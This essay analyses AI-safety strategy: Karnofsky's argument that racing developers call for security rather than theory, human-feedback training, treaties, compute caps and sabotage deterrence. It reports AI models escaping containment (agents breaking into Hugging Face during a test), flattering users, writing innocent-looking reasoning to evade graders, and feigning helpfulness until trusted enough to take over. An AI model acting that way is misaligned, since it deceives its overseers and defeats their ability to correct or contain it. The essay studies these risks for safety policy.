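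The laboratory also has to know whether the tool's answers are right. Yudkowsky endorsed a summary of his argument in which this is a reason to keep human experts in safety theory, since somebody has to judge what the program produces. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, but they would still have to decide whether the theorem describes what people mean by safety. A Scientist AI could estimate the probability that a proposed agent is safe, which would be very valuable if the estimate were reliable. But there would be no record of how superintelligent agents behave to test it against.

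Karnofsky goes too far in claiming that a tool would make earlier theory unnecessary, because people who already understood the problem would ask it better questions and recognise more of its bad answers. Still, a tool that did even a few years' worth of research before anyone built the first dangerous agent could be more useful than everything the Institute had produced by 2012. That research would protect people from other developers' agents only if those developers used it.

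### As a check on other people's agents

Bengio and colleagues suggest placing a Scientist AI between an agent and the world. It would estimate the probability that an action proposed by the agent would cause serious harm, and block it if the probability exceeded a limit people had set. Strictly speaking, the system is more than a tool because it blocks actions without waiting for a person to decide, but it applies a fixed rule and has no plan of its own.

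Using a non-agent AI to check agents fits the inevitability premise best, because this role assumes that people will build agents. It also matters less that tools are easy to turn into agents once agents are common. It still matters somewhat, because a checker has to understand the consequences of an agent's actions about as well as the agent does, and someone who stole the checker could use that understanding to build a more capable agent.

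The benefit depends on who installs the check. If ten agents each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 65%. If all ten had a check that prevented nine disasters in ten, that chance would fall to about 10%. If one owner refused, it would be 18%. The owners who refuse will probably be the careless ones. If nine careful owners had reduced their own agents' risk to 1% each while the tenth stayed at 10%, the chance of a disaster would be 18% without checks. Adding checks to the nine careful owners' agents would reduce it only to 11%.

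Even careful owners would have reasons to loosen the limit. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, 100 of them dangerous, and the check blocks 99% of the dangerous actions and 1% of the harmless ones. It would stop 99 dangerous actions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 99% of the interruptions would be false alarms. A company in a close race would be tempted to raise the limit or remove the check, and its competitors could not easily tell. The agents that most need a check would be the least likely to have one unless the law required checks and inspectors could confirm that they were running.

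## Karnofsky's answer that a race calls for security, not theory or awareness

A law that forced careless owners to install a check would be an example of what Karnofsky recommended in 2012. In a short passage of his post headed "Race for power", Karnofsky considered the claim that developers would build agents to gain power quickly and outrun each other. He didn't endorse the claim, since he expected tools. He argued that people who believed it should draw a very different conclusion from the Institute's. Step by step, the argument is:

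1. Conventional wisdom holds that it is extremely dangerous to let a computer act in the world until one is very sure that it will help rather than harm.
2. A programmer who launches an AGI as an agent to gain power is therefore deliberately ignoring what people know about safety, out of "shortsighted greed".
3. Applying safety theory would slow the project greatly, just as ordinary caution and testing would.
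4. A programmer who won't spend time on testing won't spend it on theory either.
5. So theory and awareness will not change what this programmer does, and the right response is security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents.

The first four steps describe one kind of person, and the fifth recommends what everyone else should work on. That recommendation follows only if reckless programmers are the main danger and security measures can work without theory and awareness.

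The passage also addresses only half of the Institute's plan. Reckless programmers could ignore a theory, but the Institute also planned to build a Friendly AI powerful enough to stop all rivals, which would itself be the security measure. Karnofsky objected to this part separately, arguing that such an agent would very probably turn out badly.

The Institute never directly answered the passage. Yudkowsky's reply was about tools, and he acknowledged that it left other points for his colleagues. The Institute's director then wrote that even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could build an agent and destroy the world. That is a reason to expect agents, but it gives the seventh team no reason to use the Institute's theory.

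### Greedy builders and mistaken ones

Step 2 assumes that the programmer knows about the danger, but many people who wanted to build AGI in 2012 thought they had already dealt with it. *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* names Ben Goertzel, J. Storrs Hall and Bill Hibbard among those who had called research on Friendly AI silly because the solution was obvious, though each had a different solution in mind. If their designs are dangerous, it is because they made a mistake, not because they ignored caution out of greed, and a good theory might help them find the mistake.

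Yudkowsky knew of one designer who had been persuaded. Marcus Hutter had defined his ideal agent, AIXI, so precisely that after some discussion with the Institute he accepted that it would kill its users and seize control of its own reward. But Yudkowsky called Hutter a rare exception. When he explained how their systems would go wrong, most designers replied that of course they hadn't meant that. He had given up on convincing them and offered to explain the flaw to a neutral judge instead. This is Yudkowsky's side of the story, but if it is fair, mistaken builders may be nearly as hard to influence as greedy ones.

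Karnofsky later found his own reasons to doubt that builders knew the danger. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI. He got the impression that their colleagues had no concrete reasons to dismiss the risks the Institute wrote about, but were mostly uninterested in them or afraid of looking unserious. "Conventional wisdom" about testing software did not include the idea that an AGI might resist its makers.

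A commenter on Less Wrong tried to work out when the race passage applies. The commenter was less worried about agents with narrow jobs, such as a self-driving car whose owners can replace it if they dislike how it drives, than about "independent" AIs, which act over a very broad range with no person or competitor to check them. If people build independent AIs because of an arms race, or because they are mad scientists, the commenter thought Karnofsky had a very strong argument that studying Friendliness is irrelevant. Otherwise, the commenter saw little reason to expect anyone to build a powerful independent AI. In either case, few people would use the Institute's theory. The commenter still saw a role for persuasion, because AI researchers who came to see independent AIs as a real risk would want to avoid them.

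The commenter may have conceded too much about arms races. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an Astral Codex Ten post, argues that if AI is an ordinary technology, it matters little who develops it first. The race matters only if AI could give the winner enormous power, and then the winner has a strong reason to want the AI under control. Even a greedy person who understood the danger would want some protection from it.

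How much protection a racer will adopt depends on how much it reduces their chance of success. In July 2025 Karnofsky told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that some people in AI might happily accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of creating the most successful business in history. Suppose such a person values success at W and counts disaster as a loss of D. They will race if W is greater than D. Now suppose a precaution would halve the chance of disaster to 5% and cut the chance of success to 8%. It lowers their expected gain by 0.02W and their expected loss by 0.05D, so it is worth taking if D is more than 0.4W. Someone who considers disaster half as bad as success is good will therefore join the race and take the precaution.

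If the precaution cut the chance of success to 5% instead, it would be worth taking only if D were greater than W, and nobody with those values would have joined the race. Step 4 therefore holds for precautions that greatly reduce the chance of success but not for those that reduce it only slightly, so the argument depends heavily on step 3's claim that safety theory would greatly slow a project.

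### What it takes to make a builder careful

To compare how theory, awareness and security affect different builders, suppose each builder adopts a precaution when its expected benefit plus the expected penalty for skipping it exceeds the cost. The expected benefit is the builder's own estimate, which may be far from the truth. In this invented example, five builders consider a precaution that costs 10, and research might halve that cost.

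| Benefit the builder expects | Adopts at a cost of 10? | Adopts at a cost of 5? | Penalty needed at a cost of 10 | Penalty needed at a cost of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Yes | Yes | None | None |
| 20 | Yes | Yes | None | None |
| 12 | Yes | Yes | None | None |
| 8 | No | Yes | More than 2 | None |
| 1 | No | No | More than 9 | More than 4 |

With no penalty, three of the five builders adopt the precaution, and a fourth adopts it if the cost is halved. Awareness could also persuade the fourth builder by raising the benefit that builder expects from 8 to more than 10. Karnofsky's reckless programmer is the fifth builder, who refuses even at half the cost.

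He was right that such a person needs a penalty, but research makes the penalty easier to impose. If inspectors catch one offender in ten, the punishment must be ten times the expected penalty, so reducing the expected penalty needed from 9 to 4 reduces the punishment from 90 to 40.

Winning over the fourth builder is also worthwhile even if the fifth still refuses. Suppose that each builder who skips the precaution has an independent 20% chance of causing a disaster, and each who adopts it has a 2% chance. The chance of at least one disaster is about 40% when three builders adopt it, 26% when four do and 10% when all five do. In this example, making the precaution less burdensome removes almost as much of the danger as the penalty does. But if the fifth builder were nearly certain to cause a disaster, everyone else's caution would make almost no difference, and Karnofsky's conclusion would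 be right.

The fifth builder might expect so little benefit because it thinks a disaster is very unlikely, or because it doesn't care much if one happens. Evidence can change its mind in the first case but not in the second. Outsiders can't easily tell the two cases apart, and a builder that profits from going fast has a motive to believe that going fast is safe.

A shared rule would also reduce the burden of the precaution. Perhaps only 2 of the 10 comes from the work itself, and the other 8 comes from falling behind rivals who skip it. If every builder had to adopt the precaution, none would fall behind for doing so, and the burden would drop to 2. Four of the builders would then adopt it willingly, and an expected penalty just above 1 would be enough for the fifth. Security measures can therefore make careful builders' choices easier as well as restrain reckless ones.

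### Adding safety late

People in the Institute's circle disagreed about whether safety theory has to be expensive. In October 2013 Karnofsky met with Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and the researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei (Amodei later co-founded Anthropic). Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is a transcript of their discussion.

Yudkowsky largely agreed with Karnofsky about careless developers. He had never had much hope of giving some random AGI project results that would make its AI safe when it was about to destroy the world. He thought a project had to care about safety from the start and design its whole system accordingly. Parts of a carelessly built AI might be reusable, he thought, but nobody could add a Friendly design to the finished system. Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software, which designers structure differently than they would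 if they only wanted it to work. Muehlhauser thought the fastest route to AGI was probably a messy combination of machine learning and narrow programs, which would not be structured for safety.

If so, safety theory is useless to a developer in a hurry, as step 3 claims. The Institute could still justify its research as work for a careful team, possibly its own.

Steinhardt disagreed. He said that the more technical research people do on safety, the later in a project developers can apply it. Building safety in from the beginning needs the least research but much more outreach, because somebody has to persuade developers before they start. On this view, theory and awareness are partly substitutes, and good enough theory could help even a developer who hadn't thought about safety until the system was nearly finished.

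Amodei and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether an AI has to be fairly safe to work. Amodei suggested that many potentially dangerous AIs would fail first for ordinary reasons, so safety and usefulness might go together to some extent. Yudkowsky replied that they go together only because an AI has to work to be safe, and that it can still work without being safe.

### The spread of human feedback

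The history of human-feedback training is the best test of this disagreement so far. In 2013 Steinhardt mentioned programs that work out a driver's goals by watching them drive, and thought developers would have good reasons to solve the broader problem of teaching an AI what people want. Yudkowsky asked who was working on it. Steinhardt didn't know of anyone, and Yudkowsky expected that to still be true in 30 years.

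In 2017 Paul Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They were partly interested in safety, since an AI given a badly written goal may do something its designers never wanted. In their method, a person watches two short clips of a system's behaviour and chooses the better one. A second program learns to predict these choices, and the system learns to behave in ways that program scores highly. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, without anyone writing a definition of a backflip.

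OpenAI later applied the method to language models. Ouyang and colleagues reported in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022) that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Applying human feedback to a model of GPT-3's full size took less than 2% of the computation used for GPT-3's original training. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT later that year, and its main competitors used it too.

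This counts against step 3, because developers applied a method from safety research late in their projects, at little cost, in the middle of a race. It also supports Steinhardt's idea that more research lets developers add safety later. But it is little evidence about whether developers will make sacrifices for safety. Under the adoption rule, even a builder who cared nothing about safety would have adopted the method, because its commercial benefit was larger than its cost.

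It also doesn't show that the method is adequate. Yudkowsky had warned in the same conversation that the things people approve of include "all the ways you fool humans". A system trained to win approval can learn to flatter its users or hide its mistakes, which becomes more dangerous as the system gets better at it. The method also made language models far easier to sell, which probably drew more money into the race. So a precaution that spreads because it improves products may reduce one danger but make others arrive sooner.

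OpenAI's treatment of its models' reasoning is a better test, because customers don't notice it. The models write out their reasoning before answering, and automated graders score their work during training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI describes keeping that reasoning hidden from the graders. If graders penalized suspicious reasoning, a model might learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while behaving just as badly, and the reasoning would no longer help people detect misconduct.

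The practice probably puts OpenAI at some disadvantage, since a grader that could see the reasoning would have more information. A leading company in a close race has therefore adopted a precaution its customers would never have asked for, because of a fairly subtle idea from safety research. But the disadvantage is small, and outsiders mostly have to trust that OpenAI follows the practice. A company under more pressure could quietly abandon it, so Karnofsky's case for enforcement is stronger there.

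### What awareness work has achieved

Karnofsky's career is good evidence that awareness work can have large effects. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalled skimming Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* before it came out in 2014. Its message seemed to him much the same as the Institute's, though clearer, and he would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. Instead, the book got a lot of favourable attention. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving an AI the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky's friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues, and he found the published criticisms unconvincing. He had assumed that strong counterarguments existed, but a conference on AI risk in early 2015 convinced him that they did not.

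Karnofsky's change of mind led to a change in funding. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he announced that the subject would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy that year and that he was placing a larger bet on it than on its other focus areas. This shows that awareness work can help even if no greedy programmer listens, because it can persuade funders like him to pay for research or security measures. That is consistent with the race passage, where he claimed only that awareness would not stop a greedy programmer.

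Work to raise awareness of AGI's risks also brought in people who wanted to build it. Elon Musk, who had praised *Superintelligence*, gave $10 million to AI safety research in early 2015. He later gave several times as much to OpenAI, a company that builds AI, although it also did safety research. Fear of AGI may have prompted those gifts too.

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funded and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing a critic, but the story about DeepMind fits other reports. Peter Thiel, one of the Institute's best-known supporters, was an early investor in DeepMind. Karnofsky had noticed in 2012 that Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, which was hard to reconcile with the Institute's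 belief that AGI would be catastrophic by default.

DeepMind's founders wanted to build AGI anyway and might have found the money elsewhere. OpenAI is a clearer example, because Altman and Musk cited Google's lead in AI as a reason for founding it. A warning about AGI contains two claims: that AGI would be extremely powerful, and that its makers might lose control of it. Anyone who believes the first more firmly than the second has a reason to join the race.

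A warning of this kind changes both sides of the comparison in the adoption rule. Suppose it raises the benefit the fourth builder expects from the precaution from 8 to 11. If the loss from delay stayed at 10, the builder would take the precaution. But if the builder also decides that winning is more valuable, and the loss from delay therefore rises to 14, the builder still refuses.

People who worried about a race between countries saw this problem early. The Foundational Research Institute (2013), which studied ways to reduce future suffering, recommended considering international cooperation but was reluctant to talk too openly about an arms race, in case that accelerated one. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* explains that governments which took AI more seriously might start racing earlier, leaving less time for research on Friendly AI. It quotes the philosopher David Chalmers,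 who discussed the risks of an intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at West Point. They mostly agreed that the American military would not try to prevent the creation of AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to create it first.

The cadets and staff had heard about the danger and rejected prevention anyway, much as Karnofsky expected a programmer to reject theory. Their reaction is also a problem for his own remedy, security, because he wrote about an individual programmer whom somebody else could stop. If a government is in the race, the people who would have to impose security may be the ones most eager to launch an agent.

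More recent evidence is somewhat more encouraging. In July 2026, two months before Amodei's essay, employees of AI companies called for a slower approach in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Some of them presumably joined the race because of earlier warnings. Their letter suggests that awareness can also create support for limits among the people they would restrict. However, the people who sign such letters are the ones most likely to be careful anyway, and Karnofsky's argument concerns those who would see the letter as an opportunity to get ahead.

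### Why security needs theory and awareness

Security measures will not exist unless somebody wants them. A legislature is unlikely to pass a costly law against a danger its members think is imaginary, and officials will not enforce a treaty for long if they believe it only helps their rivals.

Shulman (2011), who worked at the Singularity Institute, compared agreements to control AI with agreements to control nuclear weapons. He noted that an AI arms race might be "winner-take-all", whereas a country that lags slightly in drones can still defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones. AI development could also cause an accidental catastrophe. He concluded that countries would gain more from controlling AI than from nuclear treaties, but that an AI agreement would be harder to verify and enforce.

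A government that believes only that the winner takes everything has a strong reason to race. If it also believes the other part of Shulman's case, that the winner might lose control, it has a reason to want everyone to stop, including itself. Awareness of the risk of accidents is therefore part of what would make an agreement attractive. Shulman was making this case at the Institute a year before Karnofsky's post, so the Institute was already working on more than how to make an AGI Friendly.

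The people who enforce a rule against unsafe agents also need to know which agents are unsafe. Suppose developers want to launch 100 agents, ten of them dangerous. A rough test that catches 60% of the dangerous agents and wrongly rejects 20% of the safe ones would let four dangerous agents through and block 18 safe ones. Better theory could reduce both kinds of error. This is close to Yudkowsky's point about a neutral judge, since an inspector could act on a criticism that the inventor of a dangerous design may never accept.

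Governments could avoid this problem by banning every agent above some level of ability. They would need to measure ability, which is hard, but they would not need a theory of Friendliness. In the example, the ban would stop all ten dangerous agents but also block 90 safe ones. Someone who expects a single dangerous agent to kill everybody may gladly accept that, but the developers of the 90 would have good reasons to oppose the ban. Karnofsky can therefore do without much of the theory if he accepts a stricter rule, but that rule would need wider support.

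Testing may also fail in the cases that matter most. In 2025 Karnofsky described how an AI that wanted to take over might do best by being helpful, harmless and honest while people gave it more and more responsibility, and making its attempt only once they depended on it for everything. Researchers might see signs of deception inside the model, but he thought they were unlikely to have convincing proof if it had never misbehaved. An inspector who judged it by its behaviour would approve it. Only a better understanding of how such systems work could justify a different decision, so the security measures Karnofsky preferred might depend on the kind of research he had dismissed.

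### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the most serious incident for testing the two sides' arguments. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, during a test of the agents' hacking skills, and Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), published by OpenAI, the company discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

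In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them, more than to steal the answers.

OpenAI was testing the agents, as conventional wisdom recommends, and was wrong about how well it had contained them. That doesn't fit Karnofsky's description of somebody who releases an agent in the hope of gaining power, and it supports the reply that builders may be mistaken rather than greedy. The race may still have contributed, since a company with more time might have checked the isolation more carefully, but we can't tell from this incident alone.

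OpenAI also knew more than almost anyone about the risks. It had employed safety researchers since it was founded, but failed to prevent the attack or notice promptly that its own agents were responsible. Better containment and monitoring would have helped, while more warnings about AGI probably would not, so the incident supports Karnofsky on this point. But a law that applied only when companies release agents to the public would not have covered it, because OpenAI was still testing the agents.

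The attack also looks like one of the warnings that Yudkowsky thought would never come. He said in 2013 that he would be much more optimistic if he expected a series of gradually larger AI disasters, because people could see where the trend was leading. He did not expect one, since he thought that an AI able to improve itself would become overwhelmingly powerful too quickly. OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack, and Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (September 2026) that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation. An incident like this can raise awareness as a campaign does, and it is harder to dismiss. But Karnofsky's patient AI would give no such warning, because it behaves well until it is in charge.

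### Karnofsky's later views

By 2016 Karnofsky had given up several of the beliefs behind his post. He had come to think that reinforcement learning might make it much easier and faster to build an effective agent than an effective tool. He had once assumed that programmers could generally make an AI's reasoning transparent, but the success of deep learning, which trains large neural networks, made him doubt this.

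These changes strengthen the case for safety research. If tools had been the normal way to build AGI, most developers would have been fairly safe without any theory, and only reckless ones would have built agents. Once agents are easier to build than tools, careful developers will build them too and will need to know how to make them safe.

In 2023 Karnofsky recommended a four-part plan: research on giving AI the right goals, standards and monitoring, a successful and careful AI laboratory, and information security. Two of these are security measures of the kind he had asked for in 2012, and the other two resemble the Institute's plans, which he had criticized.

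In his 2025 interview with Wiblin, Karnofsky still expected many developers to race whatever Anthropic did, but he no longer concluded that safety research was useless to them. He thought a company that planned well could get very large safety benefits at a very small cost, and that its competitors would then adopt the same measures. He now gives the reply that theory can make safety cheaper as a reason for working at an AI company.

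His model for this was a campaign for farm animals, in which Open Philanthropy funded advocates who asked grocers and fast-food companies to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. Laws would have achieved more, but companies were far easier to influence. In Karnofsky's telling, ten protesters would show up, and the company would make the pledge because it disliked the publicity. Companies kept perhaps half of these pledges or a little more, but he considered the campaign one of the most successful things Open Philanthropy had funded. It worked because the measure was cheap enough that even a small penalty could persuade companies to agree to it. He thought people should develop equally cheap measures for AI companies.

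Each farm that keeps a cage-free pledge helps its own hens, whatever other farms do, but partly kept pledges by AI companies might do much less for humanity because one careless company could endanger everyone. Karnofsky answered that partial success might still be enough. If responsible companies controlled most of the computing power and the best models, their AIs could help detect and defeat a rogue AI. He observed that the side with 90% of the resources usually wins. This assumes that the responsible companies would have time to react and that their own AIs would be trustworthy.

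Karnofsky rated humanity's handling of AI at close to zero out of ten and thought the odds of a good outcome were roughly 50% if people stayed as reckless as they were. He accepted undemanding voluntary measures as a way to improve those odds, but he didn't claim they would make AI safe or treat them as a substitute for government policy.

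## What security measures could do if agents are coming anyway

In 2012, Karnofsky advised stopping people from launching unsafe agents. But he was answering the claim that somebody will launch one whatever anyone does, and if that is true, laws, inspections and sanctions will fail too.

### A test for both sides

People who want to build first face the same difficulty, because the Institute's Friendly AI was meant to prevent later unsafe agents. If prevention is possible, a careful developer loses the main reason for going first. So someone who calls a ban hopeless but still wants to build first has to argue that an AI would be better at prevention than governments.

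That may be true, since a superhuman agent could watch far more than human inspectors can. But the plan also requires the careful group to win the race and build a safe agent. In the model of entry, the newcomer had a 20% chance of finishing first, a 70% chance that its agent would be safe and a 50% chance that a safe agent would stop later unsafe ones. With those invented numbers, the plan has a 7% chance of working. If governments had even a 10% chance of enforcing a lasting ban, they would be more likely than the newcomer to stop the unsafe agents.

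The test is too strict in one respect, because it counts prevention as a failure unless it works forever. Suppose the chance that somebody launches an unsafe agent is 10% each year, and security measures cut this to 2%. The chance of getting through ten years without a launch rises from 35% to 82%, although a launch within a century remains very likely.

Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, gives a similar answer to people who think it is too late to stop AGI. He accepts that scientists may already have found most of the principles needed to build it, but argues that just making a catastrophe less likely would be a win.

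### What a delay is worth

Delay is useful if people use the time to work on safety. Suppose researchers have a 5% chance each year of learning how to make a powerful agent safe. Over a ten-year delay, their chance of success would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Over twenty years, it would be about 64%.

The researchers are racing against whoever might launch an unsafe agent. If they succeed with probability s each year, and somebody launches one with probability h in each year that they fail, the chance that they succeed first is s/(s + h − sh). With s at 5% and h at 10%, that chance is 34%. Cutting h to 2% raises it to 72%, although someone would still be certain to launch an unsafe agent eventually if the researchers never succeeded.

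This calculation assumes that developers adopt the safe method once it exists, and that the restrictions don't slow the research. Anthropic argues that safety researchers need advanced models to study. If a ban on such models cut the yearly chance of success from 5% to 2.5%, the chance of succeeding first would still be 56%. A cut to 1% would bring that chance back to 34%, cancelling the benefit of the delay.

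A delay long enough to matter has to cover nearly everyone, because its length depends on who takes part. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without making other countries do so, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. If researchers have a 5% chance of success each year, six months gives them a 2.5% chance and two years about 10%.

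### Limits on computation, and liability

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes that the countries that host AI systems impose two caps. Developers could use no more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in total to produce an AI's output, including those used to train it, and could not run the AI faster than 10²⁰ operations per second. They would have to report their use of computing power once it reached a hundredth of either cap. The speed cap is there because a system that works much faster than its supervisors is hard to supervise.

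Governments would enforce the caps mainly through chips, which are much harder to copy or hide than software. One company, ASML, makes the machines needed to etch advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. Each chip could contain a secret key for signing messages. If a monitoring station messaged a chip and received a signed reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip would have to be less than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. The manufacturer could also make chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new licence, or that can connect only to approved chips.

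Aguirre concedes that a cap on computation is unlikely to prevent a disruptive AGI unless the cap is quite low. His cap is mainly a barrier to superintelligence. It was higher than the amount of computation used to train any model by March 2025. Four months later, xAI released Grok 4, which took about half the permitted amount to train, according to a speculative estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

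To discourage AGI itself, Aguirre would make developers strictly liable for systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable, all three together. A victim would not have to prove negligence, every company that helped make the system could be responsible for the damage, and executives could sometimes face criminal charges. Developers could escape these rules by showing that a system lacked one of the three properties or that they could reliably control it. A self-driving car, for example, is autonomous but narrow, and Karnofsky's tool would be general but passive. Courts could also order a company to stop work that endangered the public.

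Liability would work best against moderate harms, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is considering a project with a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company's expected loss is only 1% of its value, or $10 billion. If it expects to earn $50 billion from the project, it will go ahead. And nobody could sue after human extinction. Aguirre accepts that liability is ultimately the wrong way to prevent large-scale risks, and would use it while governments set up an agency to license advanced systems. Developers of the most dangerous systems would need to demonstrate safety before they started training.

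### Protecting the weights

A licensed developer still has to stop other people from taking its model. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can run it. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) of MIRI (not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize) notes that a company may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model but only a few to run it. The weights of the largest freely downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief could copy that much data over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours.

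The developer has to take most of these measures itself, by limiting who can access the weights and how much data can leave its computers. An outside inspector could check both limits. Bengio writes that the leading laboratories lack a strong security culture, and that people outside them largely agree on the need for much stronger security. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think a spy could get into most AI companies with a single undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging program. Spies could also bribe or threaten employees.

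Theft of model weights is a particular problem for the argument for building AGI first. If a careful developer builds AGI first and then has its weights stolen, it has supplied an AGI to the careless groups it hoped to forestall. Those groups could remove the safety training cheaply, without the newest chips, and no one could recall the copies. Protecting weights does not, however, stop a developer from training a dangerous agent of its own.

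### A verified halt

MIRI, which Karnofsky criticized in 2012 for wanting to build an AGI, now wants governments to ban AGI development. Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They intend the halt to begin before anyone builds an AGI that could take over AI research. People could keep using existing models.

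The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. This limit is strict, since DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which anybody can download, took four to five times as many operations as it permits.

Inspectors would do their work in stages:

1. Find the existing AI chips, using sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and inspections at short notice.
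2. Track new chips from the few factories that make them.
3. Move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, into monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
4. Check that the chips in those buildings are running existing models or doing permitted training.

The coalition would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or that would help cheats evade the inspectors. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Members would put diplomatic pressure and sanctions on countries that broke the rules, and would eventually disrupt their projects by any other means available.

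Peter Barnett describes several ways such a treaty might fail. Governments that expect a ban might stockpile chips. They might refuse to let rivals into military data centres, even if they had nothing to hide. If a dangerous model already exists, its owner may be unable to prove that every copy has been deleted. Inspectors would then have to monitor all chips able to run it, instead of only the large clusters able to train it.

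Leaving chips in use also means that a country could expel the inspectors and start training at once. Scher and colleagues considered getting rid of the chips and the factories, which a violator might need ten years or more to rebuild. They decided that this would cost too much and that strong verification and a willingness to act would probably be enough. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, as arms-control agreements often have.

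### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the great powers to halt AI development voluntarily, because armed forces want dangerous capabilities such as hacking and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They also reject an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, because China would have reason to attack the project whether or not the United States kept control of what it built.

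They propose that states deter each other with threats of sabotage. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the threat of nuclear retaliation that discouraged both sides in the Cold War from attacking. A state that discovered a rival's attempt to dominate through AI could respond in increasingly serious ways:

1. Spy on the project and its staff.
2. Damage it secretly, for example by corrupting training data or making chips fail more often.
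3. Attack the data centre or its power plant openly through computer networks.
4. Bomb the data centre or the power plant.
5. Threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a developer got 4 for building alone and 3 if both sides held back. If sabotage ruins the project with probability m and leaves the developer with nothing, building alone is worth 4(1 − m). This is less than 3 when m is above one quarter, so a developer that expects its rival to hold back will hold back too. The threat can work even if sabotage usually fails, as long as the developer believes it.

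Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers, because sabotage is fairly easy. But since their paper appeared, companies have kept training and releasing much stronger models. Either rival governments did not consider those models threatening enough to justify an attack, or they are less willing to attack than Hendrycks and colleagues suppose. States would also have to agree on which projects were intolerable, and developers would be tempted to stop just below any threshold the states chose.

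Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider deterrence promising, but they expect it to slow AI development rather than halt it permanently, and they warn that it could lead to military escalation. If companies made their projects very hard to hack or sabotage, a rival could stop them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Deterrence therefore conflicts with protecting the weights, since better defences against thieves would also keep out saboteurs. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to protect weights from terrorists and other rogue actors, but a defence good enough to stop one government's spies would probably stop another's too.

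The proposals for a treaty and for deterrence both combine an agreement with a threat. Scher and colleagues would ultimately rely on disrupting the projects of countries that cheat. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the fear of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections, and they do not intend the standoff to last for decades. The proposals differ mostly over whether the agreement or the threat should come first.

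### Efficiency gains

Limits on computation weaken as developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given capability was falling about threefold each year, and MIRI's draft treaty uses that figure. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Hardware is also improving, so the same money buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. Together, these trends would reduce the cost of a $100 million training run to about $1.7 million in three years.

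The threefold figure may be too low. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 38 tests on one scale and got higher estimates, which they considered broadly consistent with earlier ones. Peter Barnett cites estimates ranging from threefold to 60-fold a year.

To see what this would mean for MIRI's treaty, suppose a group hides 16 H100s, the most it could own without monitoring, and each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. The group would need about two years to train a model using 10²⁴ operations. The table shows how long the group would need to train an equally capable model if it started three years later.

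| Yearly gain in efficiency | Fall in computation needed after three years | Time the 16 chips would need |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27-fold | 27 days |
| 6 times | 216-fold | 3 days |
| 60 times | 216,000-fold | 5 minutes |

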